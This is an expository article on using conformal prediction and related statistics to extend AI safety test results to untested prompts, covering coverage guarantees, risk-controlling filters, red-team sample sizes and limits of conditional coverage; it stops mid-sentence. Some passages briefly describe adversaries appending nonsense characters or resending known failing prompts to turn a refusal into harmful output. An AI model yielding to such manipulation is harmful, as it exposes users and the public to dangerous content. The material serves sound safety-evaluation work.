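# Conformal prediction and statistical guarantees for extending AI test results to untested inputs

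## Test results, new inputs and what a coverage guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for drawing a conclusion about the next case from the cases already seen. The user supplies examples with known outcomes and picks an error rate, say 10 per cent. The method then returns a set of possible outcomes for a new example, or an upper limit on its outcome, that has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the method works for small and large samples and assumes nothing about the model that makes the predictions or the shape of the data's distribution. However, the new example must arise in the same way as the old ones.

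People who test AI models can grade a thousand outputs, or a hundred thousand, but the model will then receive inputs that nobody tested.

A test has an input, an output from the model and a grade. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running such tests, a dataset holds the prompts and grading guidance, a "solver" obtains the output, and a "scorer" grades it. The solver can also rewrite the prompt, hold a conversation over several turns, or place the model in an agent scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). For statistical purposes, all of this is part of the input, which is everything the model receives plus the settings it runs under, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the tools and the sampling settings. A team that tests a model with web search off and ships it with web search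 on has graded one set of inputs and deployed on another, even if users type the same words as the test prompts.

The usual summary of test results, the share of tests passed, does not separate performance on the tested inputs from performance on untested ones. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST ran 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that the two need different error bars. Those for generalized accuracy are wider because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly beyond it. A conformal guarantee also extends test results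 to untested questions, but it concerns a single new question, whereas generalized accuracy is an average over many.

### The basic terms

$X_i$ is the input of test $i$, and $Y_i$ is its outcome. The untested input is $X_{n+1}$, and its outcome $Y_{n+1}$ is not yet known. The $n$ graded pairs $(X_1,Y_1),\ldots,(X_n,Y_n)$ form the *calibration set* if the developer kept them out of all training.

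Data points are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely. For example, a tester who picks 1,001 prompts at random from a log and grades all but one has no reason to think the ungraded prompt is special. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain the idea with tiles in a bag. Joe writes each value he observed on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag and shakes it. Bill looks inside and finds one 3, two 4s and two 7s. If the values are exchangeable, the chance that the last one Joe observed was a 4 is two in five. Independent draws from one source and random draws without replacement from a finite pool are both exchangeable.

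Exchangeable points can still depend on one another. Suppose someone blindly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and tosses it twice. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09, so the order carries no information, yet a first head raises the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.82. Exchangeability rules out a drift or a pattern in time. The order of the results therefore matters if a tester writes each prompt after studying the last failure, or if a laboratory replaces its grading model halfway through.

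A *nonconformity score* is a number that measures how badly an outcome fits what one would expect for its input, with larger numbers for worse fits. If the forecast was 20 degrees and the day reached 26, the score might be 6. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so a true class rated at 0.7 scores 0.3. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score gives a useless answer. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are pure random noise. The prediction sets still contain the truth as often as promised, but only because they contain a large random selection of the possible labels.

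*Coverage* is the probability that the new outcome falls inside the predicted set or below the predicted bound. The *error rate*, written $\alpha$, is the allowed probability that it does not. With $C(X_{n+1})$ for the predicted set, the guarantee reads

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

When a procedure sets an upper limit on how harmful the next output will be, an error rate of 0.05 means 95 per cent coverage. On average, the limit will be too low in at most 5 of every 100 uses.

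*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of one) in the prompt, and one layer's list at the last token gives a fixed-length description of the prompt. Conformal prediction does not require activations, but a tester can compute a score from them. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses a score based on the model's internal representations for question answering, in an otherwise standard conformal procedure.

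### How much the guarantee promises

The probability in the formula is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input, so statisticians call the guarantee *marginal*. It describes the procedure as a whole, and someone looking at one particular answer may have reason to trust that answer less than the stated rate suggests.

Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a predictor that has 95 per cent coverage and must choose between two labels. Sometimes it returns both labels, which is certain to be right, and sometimes it returns the empty set, which is certain to be wrong. Both results are compatible with 95 per cent coverage. Before seeing any data, a bettor could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the prediction, but would want to withdraw the offer after seeing an empty set. Similarly, a limit on harm that holds for 95 per cent of inputs does not necessarily hold with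 95 per cent probability for an input that already looks strange.

A predictor that always answered "some harm grade between 0 and 1" would have perfect coverage but provide no useful information. Shafer and Vovk therefore distinguish *validity*, whether the coverage is as promised, from *efficiency*, whether the sets are small enough to be informative. Exchangeability guarantees validity whichever score is used, but efficiency depends on how well the score suits the data.

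### Where the method came from

The idea took shape at Royal Holloway, University of London, where Alexander Gammerman presented an early form of it in his 1996 inaugural lecture. He asked why a learner who wants to classify one new example should first work out a general rule for all examples. Gammerman (2025), in *Machine Learning*, reprints the lecture with later remarks. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, turned the idea into an algorithm for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends on a few of the training points, called support vectors. The algorithm adds the new point to the data under each of its two possible labels in turn and counts the support vectors. Few points are support vectors, so a label that makes the new point one of them is suspect, and the smaller the fraction of points that are support vectors, the more suspect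 the label is.

After training on 800 examples, the algorithm made five errors on 100 handwritten 2s and 7s, while an ordinary support vector machine made one. But it also gave a confidence for each prediction, typically between 90 and 95 per cent.

This early version used what statisticians now call e-values, which resemble the payoffs of bets against a hypothesis. As Vovk (2020) recounts in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, replacing them with the more familiar p-values produced conformal prediction proper. The now-standard "split" version computes its bound from held-out data without retraining the model. Angelopoulos and Bates date it to 2002 and say that Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003. He was then working on the first book about the method, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005).

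### Facts about the input and facts about the model

The early experiments predicted which digit an image showed, a fact about the image that no classifier could change. Some questions in AI testing are also about the input, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Others are about what the model does with the request, such as whether it refuses or whether its answer contains instructions for a weapon.

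Safety classifiers already judge requests and responses separately. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that uses one set of instructions to judge the user's message and another to judge the assistant's response, including whether it is a refusal. The two labels often differ. For example, when a model politely refuses a harmful request, the request is labeled unsafe and the response safe. Whether a request is harmful still depends on a written policy, and Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for material whose risk depends on context or audience. Once the policy is fixed, however, a request's label doesn't depend on which model receives it. A developer who releases a new version of a model can therefore keep the old labels for requests but has to label the responses again.

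The distinction matters most when somebody is trying to make the bound fail. Suppose an attacker adds a string of nonsense characters to a request for a poison recipe. The request is as harmful as before. If the tester is predicting harmfulness, the attacker has moved only the tester's instruments: the classifier's probability, the activations, the score. If the tester is predicting the model's behaviour, the same characters may turn a refusal into a recipe, and then the outcome itself has moved along with the instruments. (An attacker who rewrites the request heavily enough will at some point have made a different request, with a different true label, so the first case presupposes some limit on the rewriting.)

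A further complication is that a language model usually samples its output, so it can answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, address only this source of uncertainty. For a given prompt, they bound the probability that the model's output is harmful, using a search guided by the model's internal features to find the continuations most likely to do harm. Even a tight bound for one prompt does not apply to any other prompt.

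In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid, but the sources of variation differed. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from run to run on any one question and varied more from question to question. The two tasks look alike to a user who runs one new question once, but not to a user who asks the same question many times, because a table problem that goes wrong once will tend to go wrong again. The coverage guarantee applies to the single run, because $Y_{n+1}$ is the grade of one output and the probability accounts for both the choice of the prompt and the sampling of the answer.

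### A running example

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a model's user traffic, runs each once and grades the outputs. Most are of an ordinary kind, A, and the rest of a rarer kind, B, on which the model does much worse.

| Kind of prompt | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

Each output also has a harm grade between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as the scale allows). Failures and harm grades describe what the model did, but the developer can tell a prompt's kind, A or B, before the model runs.

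The table shows how weak a marginal guarantee can be. Kind B makes up a tenth of the traffic, so an upper limit on the harm grade with an error rate of 10 per cent could hold for every A prompt, fail for every B prompt, and still have the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage.

How much we can infer about prompt 1,001 from the 1,000 grades depends on where that prompt comes from. If it is another random draw from the same traffic, it is exchangeable with the tested prompts and the guarantee applies unchanged.

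The mix of prompts may change instead. If half of all prompts were of kind B, the overall failure rate would be 10.5 per cent, even if the model handled each kind as before. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. The developer can still use the old grades, but has to give the B tests more weight, which requires knowing or estimating how the mix has changed.

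Somebody may also choose prompts in order to cause a failure. A person who has noticed that B prompts fail most often will send only those, and can expect to succeed one time in five. A person who has seen the test results can resend one of the 29 prompts that failed, which will work every time if the model always answers the same prompt the same way. No row of the table gives the failure rate for prompts chosen like this, because they are not drawn from any population that the developer sampled. Somebody who can change only a few characters of a prompt from the ordinary traffic has less control, and the developer may still be able to prove something about that case if the limit on the changes is known and holds.

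## Calibrating a bound when new inputs come from the same source as the tests

In the simplest case, a developer's next prompt is another random draw from the traffic that supplied the tests. Split conformal prediction then turns the harm grades from those tests into an upper limit in four steps.

1. Fix the nonconformity score before looking at the calibration set. Here the score is just the harm grade.
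2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ held-out tests and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the limit for the new output.

With 999 tests and an error rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 0.95 times 1,000, or 950. If the 950th smallest harm grade is 0.3, the developer can state with 95 per cent coverage that the next output will be graded at most 0.3. The limit is 0.3 whether the 49 grades above it are all 0.31 or all 1.

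The limit can vary by prompt. If the developer has a tool that forecasts the harm grade from the prompt, the score can be the actual grade minus the forecast. The limit for a new prompt is then its forecast plus the $k$-th smallest score, and the guarantee is the same. Both the forecasting tool and the model must be trained on data other than the test prompts. A model trained on the test prompts will probably behave better on them than on new ones, which makes the limit too low.

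### Why the bound holds

Put the unknown score of the new output together with the $n$ calibration scores. If the data points are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score only if at least $k$ scores lie below it, which means that its rank is $k+1$ or higher. When no two scores are equal, the coverage is therefore

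$$P\big(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. That is the whole proof.

The $n+1$ matters most in small samples. With 20 tests and a 5 per cent error rate, the formula gives $k=20$, the largest grade. Only one test in 20 exceeds the 19th smallest grade, but its coverage is 19/21, or about 90.5 per cent.

Without ties, rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage. Ties can add much more, and they are common in AI testing because many graders use a coarse scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge that returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a developer wants 95 per cent coverage and 970 of 999 outputs get a 0, the limit is the 950th smallest grade, which is 0. That limit has coverage of about 97 per cent, and the extra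 coverage is harmless.

### What one calibration set delivers

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The true coverage of the limit from any one set might be 94.2 or 95.6 per cent.

For independent draws and continuous scores, we know exactly how this number varies. Replace each score by the share of all traffic that scores at or below it. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, so the coverage is the 950th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers. Such a number follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution, where Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. In general the distribution is Beta($k$, $n+1-k$). Here the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is

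$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1001}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. A little under half of all calibration sets give a limit with less than 95 per cent coverage, though rarely much less. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) puts the point, the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail shows how often a calibration set is unlucky.

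Luck in drawing the calibration set matters because a developer calibrates once and then uses the limit many times. Over a million prompts, 50,000 outputs would exceed the limit on average across calibration sets, but any one set could easily lead to 57,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that typically gives coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

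A developer who wants more than an average guarantee can ask for at least 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that at most one calibration set in 20 gives a limit that is too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain this by running the same procedure at a slightly stricter error rate. With 999 tests, the limit moves from the 950th to the 961st smallest grade. The limit is too low if it falls below the threshold that exactly 5 per cent of the traffic exceeds. About 50 of the 999 tests should exceed that threshold, and the chance that 38 or fewer do is about 4 per cent. The 961st smallest grade has 38 tests above it, so it can fall below the threshold only in those cases.

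The stronger claim also requires a larger minimum number of tests. The largest of 19 grades is a valid limit with 95 per cent coverage on average, but 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 95 per cent requires at least 59 tests.

A guarantee for a particular calibration set also needs independent draws, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. Suppose the population is a pool of 1,000 prompts, the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, and the developer grades 999 of the prompts, chosen at random. The limit either holds for the remaining prompt or doesn't, so the coverage given this calibration set is either 100 per cent or zero. The average coverage over all the ways of choosing the 999 is still at least 95 per cent.

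### Pass/fail grades and a filter

An upper limit is not much use when the outcome is either 0 (pass) or 1 (fail). In the running example, with 29 failures in 1,000 tests, an error rate of 5 per cent gives a limit of 0, which means the next output is predicted to pass. An error rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of 1, which allows either outcome. Developers would rather keep the failure rate below a chosen level, which requires something they can adjust.

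Suppose a filter gives every output a suspicion score and withholds those above a cutoff. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to set such a cutoff. Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the filter, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on test $i$, which is 1 if a bad output gets through and 0 otherwise. Losses can never exceed $B$, which is 1 here. Their rule picks the least strict setting that satisfies

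$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\cdots+L_n(\lambda)}{n+1} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

In effect, the rule counts the new prompt in advance as a failure. To keep the error rate to at most 1 per cent with 1,000 tests, the filter may let through at most 9 failures, so it has to stop at least 20 of the 29. The probability that the next prompt leads to a failure that the filter lets through is then at most 1 per cent.

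The proof resembles the rank argument. If the developer knew the loss on the new prompt, they could choose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ prompts was at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new prompt at that setting would also be at most $\alpha$. Because the developer doesn't know that loss, the actual rule uses the largest possible loss in its place, which gives a setting at least as strict. A stricter filter never lets more failures through, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

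The loss can be a number instead of a pass or fail. If the loss is the harm grade of each released output, the same rule limits the expected harm, so the size of the worst grades matters. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 whenever the outcome falls outside the set.

This guarantee also holds on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested it on software that marks tumours in medical images, with a limit of 10 per cent on the expected share of tumour pixels missed. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. The share missed averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

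The last step of the proof fails for losses that can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, if the loss counts both harmful outputs released and harmless outputs withheld, tightening the filter reduces the first count but can increase the second. The paper constructs cases where the expected value of such a loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever $\alpha$ the user chose. Replacing each loss with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one restores the guarantee, but the resulting filter may be useless if the loss rises a lot.

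### When every test passes

Now suppose that there is no filter and that all $n$ tests pass. Two different statements follow, and people often confuse them.

One requires only exchangeability. Before any testing,

$$P(n \text{ passes, then a failure}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A system can pass all $n$ tests and then fail on a new input only if exactly one of the $n+1$ outputs is a failure. That failure is equally likely to be in any position, so it comes last with probability $1/(n+1)$. The probability of passing every test and then failing on the new input is therefore at most $1/(n+1)$, or 0.1 per cent for 999 tests.

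The bound limits how often a tester will see 999 tests pass and then have the next output fail. It does not give the probability that the next output fails once 999 have passed, which can be much higher. Suppose exactly one prompt in a pool of 1,000 makes the model fail. A tester who draws 999 at random has one chance in 1,000 of missing that prompt, but if all 999 pass, the remaining prompt is certain to fail.

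The other statement is a confidence bound on the failure rate, and it requires independent draws. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. For 999 clean tests, the bound is 0.3 per cent, three times the figure from exchangeability. It is larger because it measures something different, the highest failure rate that would produce a clean record at least one time in 20. When some tests fail, Clopper and Pearson's exact calculation gives the corresponding bound, which is about 3.9 per cent for 29 failures in 1,000 tests.

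A third number is the probability that the next output fails given the clean record. This probability depends on a prior belief about the failure rate. If all rates seem equally plausible beforehand, it is $1/(n+2)$. That is almost the same as the number from exchangeability, which may be one reason for the confusion.

All three concern a single new attempt, but someone who wants a model to do something dangerous can try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an AI agent has to pass several milestones in order. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the tester wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 per cent. The test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at a milestone if every failure sends the agent back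 to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was in the tests, which the tests cannot check.

### Harms too rare to count

When $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the formula gives a $k$ larger than $n$. No score has that rank, so the method returns 1, the top of the harm scale, which rules out no grade. With 999 tests, the smallest error rate that gives a useful limit is 0.1 per cent, and that limit is the highest grade in the calibration set. An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 tests.

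No method that assumes only exchangeability can avoid this limit. In the pool with one bad prompt, anyone who answers "the next output will pass" after $n$ passes is wrong with probability $1/(n+1)$. Assuming independent draws helps a little, because the chance of $n$ passes and then a failure is then $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most about $0.37/n$. This reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of less than three, but a developer worried about one output in a million needs to reduce it by a factor of thousands.

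Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety benchmarks. The table gives the probability that a model with a given true harm rate will still produce a clean record, which Kaur calls false certification.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
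| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur compares eight widely used evaluation suites with these requirements. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to bound a harm rate at 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. A clean run on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. A laboratory can claim only that bound from such a run, even for a harm that might occur once in 10,000 outputs.

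Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that drop ranges from 15 to 59 per cent.

Kaur also asks when a clean record should change someone's beliefs about whether the harm rate is $p$ or half of $p$. A clean record doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate after about 138 prompts if $p$ is 1 in 100, but only after about 138,600 if $p$ is 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 independent prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean record cannot double the odds when $p$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The exact threshold depends on choices that Kaur states openly, such as the factor of two, but there would still be a threshold if those choices changed.

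Kaur audits sample sizes and assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them for each suite. The suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest measures needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur also compared two of the benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble the queries. A run with no failures on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about ordinary traffic, even at harm rates for which the benchmark has enough prompts.

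All the ways past the limit use something besides a count of passes. One is to make failures more likely during testing. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (a sustained attempt by experts to make the model misbehave) that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that single result is as strong as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented for illustration, and a laboratory would have to run the same campaign against a model it knows to be dangerous to estimate the 90 per cent figure.

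Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of harms that are rare among a model's possible answers to one prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely output, but answered 74 per cent harmfully at least once in 10,000 random samples. To estimate such small probabilities, they changed the model's activations to make harmful outputs more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each output by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the tester to calculate the probability that each model gives to each output, and nobody can calculate the equivalent probabilities for the prompts that users will send. The result is an estimate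 for one prompt and, unlike a conformal bound, has no stated error rate.

### Ordinary ways to lose the guarantee

The most tempting mistake is to tune something on the calibration set. Suppose a developer tries 20 scores or 20 versions of a filter on the same 999 tests and keeps the one with the lowest limit. The winner probably owes some of its success to luck with those tests, which won't carry over to a new prompt. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) discusses a bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla on the resulting loss of coverage, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln(\text{number of candidates})/n}$, where $n$ is the number of tests. For 20 candidates and 999 tests, it lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95 to about 89.7 per cent. The real loss is often smaller, but the developer can't promise that. Rewriting the system prompt until the calibration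 results look good also voids the guarantee, as does choosing the error rate after seeing the results (*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, 2023).

The simple remedy is to select on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest. Liang and colleagues avoid the split by including the new input in the selection step, so the procedure treats all $n+1$ points alike.

Near-duplicate prompts can violate exchangeability. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and has a language model paraphrase each one nine times. Results within a family (a prompt and its paraphrases) resemble each other, so the 1,000 results are not exchangeable with the result for a prompt from a new family. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) give every family the same total weight, whatever its size, and take the limit from the weighted scores. This restores the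 guarantee for a prompt from a new family if the families are exchangeable with one another and so are the prompts within each family. The smallest useful error rate then depends on the number of families. With 100 families it is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 1,000 exchangeable results.

Milder clustering also reduces the information that test prompts provide. If results within each family of 25 prompts have a correlation of 0.1, a standard survey formula that Kaur applies implies that the prompts provide only about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

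The fix for families doesn't quite work for the turns of a conversation, because their order matters. Later turns depend on earlier ones, and a model may behave worse after a long exchange. It is safer to grade each conversation as a single test, for example by its worst turn. Likewise, an expert red-teamer who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) deals with a related case, in which the tester has already seen some outcomes from the new group and wants to predict another.

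When a prompt is run several times, it must also be clear whether each prompt or each response counts as a test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Because the 4 is a count of prompts, a reader can bound the share of prompts that produce such a response but cannot work out the share of responses that are worse than the refusal, which is the rate a user would encounter.

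Finally, the grader has to stay the same. If a laboratory switches to a stricter grading model after calibration, new outputs will get higher grades than similar calibration outputs did, and the limit will fail more often than promised even though the tested model has not changed. The laboratory can fix this by regrading all the stored outputs with the new grader and recomputing the limit.

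## Making the claim about inputs near tested ones

In the running example, the overall failure rate is 2.9 per cent, but the rate is 1 per cent for kind A and 20 per cent for kind B. Suppose the developer wants at most 5 per cent of outputs to be failures that get past the filter. The model already meets this target on average without the filter, so the rule from conformal risk control switches the filter off, and someone who sends only B prompts gets a failure one time in five.

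Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found the same problem in real output. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. A second model split each biography into claims, and a filter removed the claims with the lowest confidence scores. They first used the same cutoff for everyone, chosen so that a biography would rarely keep more than three false claims. The error rate then varied with the number of views a person's Wikipedia page received, and the filter did worse on people the model had probably seen little text about.

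### A guarantee for a single input

Users would prefer a guarantee for the prompt they are about to send:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Statisticians call this *conditional coverage*. The probability still averages over calibration sets and the model's possible outputs, but no longer over inputs. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide conditional coverage if inputs vary continuously and the user assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on them. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, a method that provides it under these conditions returns intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

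Two models scored for harm on a scale from 0 to 1 show why. The first model's outputs always score 0. The second model behaves identically except in a tiny region around the prompt $x$, where its outputs always score 1. If the region is small enough, 1,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it and give the same results for both models. A method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage at every prompt must return a limit of 1 at $x$ at least 95 per cent of the time for the second model. Because the test results are almost certain to match, it must do so about as often for the first. A tester could match this guarantee without running any tests, by returning a limit of 1 with probability 0.95 and an empty set otherwise.

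Prompts are strings of text, so they do not vary continuously, and the theorem makes an exception for any single input with a positive probability. The exception helps with a stock prompt that makes up 5 per cent of the traffic, because about 50 of 1,000 random tests will use it. But if a prompt makes up only one millionth of the traffic, the tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, so the method must still return a limit of 1 for that prompt at least 94.9 per cent of the time.

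The same problem arises when the tester asks about the average harm at a prompt instead of the harm of one output. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and the median outcome at a given input. The tester can estimate the average by running the new prompt many times, but that requires testing the prompt.

If we assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes, coverage at each input can approach the target as the number of tests grows. But a finite set of tests cannot confirm this assumption, and it is wrong wherever adding a few characters to a harmful request makes the model comply instead of refusing.

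### Every region above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues next consider the weaker requirement of $1-\alpha$ average coverage within every set of inputs that receives at least a share $\delta$ of the traffic.

An easy way to get this is to run the ordinary procedure at error rate $\alpha\delta$. The bound then fails on at most a share $\alpha\delta$ of all inputs. Even if all those failures fell inside one region of size $\delta$, the failure rate there would be at most $\alpha\delta/\delta=\alpha$.

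With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the procedure runs at an error rate of 1 in 2,000, so it needs at least 1,999 tests to return a useful limit.

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that no other method does essentially better. The difficulty is that "any set of inputs" includes the inputs on which the model does worst. Suppose the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, and take the 1 per cent of prompts with the highest harm grades. They form a region with $\delta=0.01$, so the limit must hold for 95 per cent of them, which means for all but 0.05 per cent of the traffic. Nobody could describe this region before testing, yet the guarantee has to cover it. The theorem extends this reasoning to models that give random outputs. Let $L_P(q)$ be the shortest average interval with coverage $q$ that someone who knew the distribution $P$ could construct. Then, for continuous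 inputs,

$$\text{expected length} \ \ge\ \min_{0\le c\le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the length of the best interval at the error rate $\alpha\delta$. For smaller values of $c$, the method uses a stricter interval and sometimes replaces it, at random, with the empty set.

A useful guarantee can therefore cover only a restricted list of regions. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a list is by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For balls in $d$ dimensions, it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is at least $2n+2$, where $n$ is the number of tests, then any guarantee that assumes only exchangeability is again no better than the easy method. With 1,000 tests, this happens for balls in 2,001 or more dimensions, and a language model's activation vectors often have more entries than that.

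### Groups chosen before the results

The simplest restricted list is a set of groups that do not overlap. The developer sorts the tests into these groups and calibrates each one separately. A new prompt from group B is exchangeable with the tests in group B, so the usual proof applies within that group.

The table shows how this affects the running example at a 5 per cent error rate. The last column gives Clopper and Pearson's 95 per cent bound on the failure rate.

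| Calibration on | Prediction for the next output | Failures in the tests | Failures the filter may let through | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompts (900) | pass | 9 | 44 | 1.7% |
| B prompts (100) | pass or fail | 20 | 4 | 28% |
| All prompts (1,000) | pass | 29 | 49 | 3.9% |

Pooled calibration predicts a pass for every prompt and needs no filter. Separate calibration needs no filter for the A prompts, but for the B prompts it needs one that stops at least 16 of the 20 failures.

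The developer must define the groups by features of the input and choose them before seeing the calibration results. If someone looks through the 29 failures for a common feature and then treats the prompts with that feature as a group, they have chosen the group because it contains known failures. The feature may be a useful discovery, but calibrating the new group requires fresh tests.

Each group also needs enough tests of its own. With $m$ tests in a fixed region, the lowest error rate we can guarantee there is $1/(m+1)$. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 tests inside the region, regardless of how many lie outside it.

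Nineteen tests are a bare minimum. If draws are independent and scores are continuous, about one in seven calibration sets of that size gives a limit with coverage below 90 per cent. Dividing the traffic into many groups leaves few tests for each. If a developer spreads 1,000 random tests over 50 equally common groups, each group receives 20 on average, but by chance more than a third of the groups will receive fewer than 19.

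### Overlapping groups and other reweightings

A prompt can belong to several groups at once, for example if it is in Spanish, concerns medicine and runs to ten pages. Barber and colleagues compute a limit for every group that contains the prompt and use the highest. This is valid but cautious, and can be slow to compute when there are many groups. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead calibrate all the groups together.

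They start by rewriting conditional coverage. A method has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input if and only if

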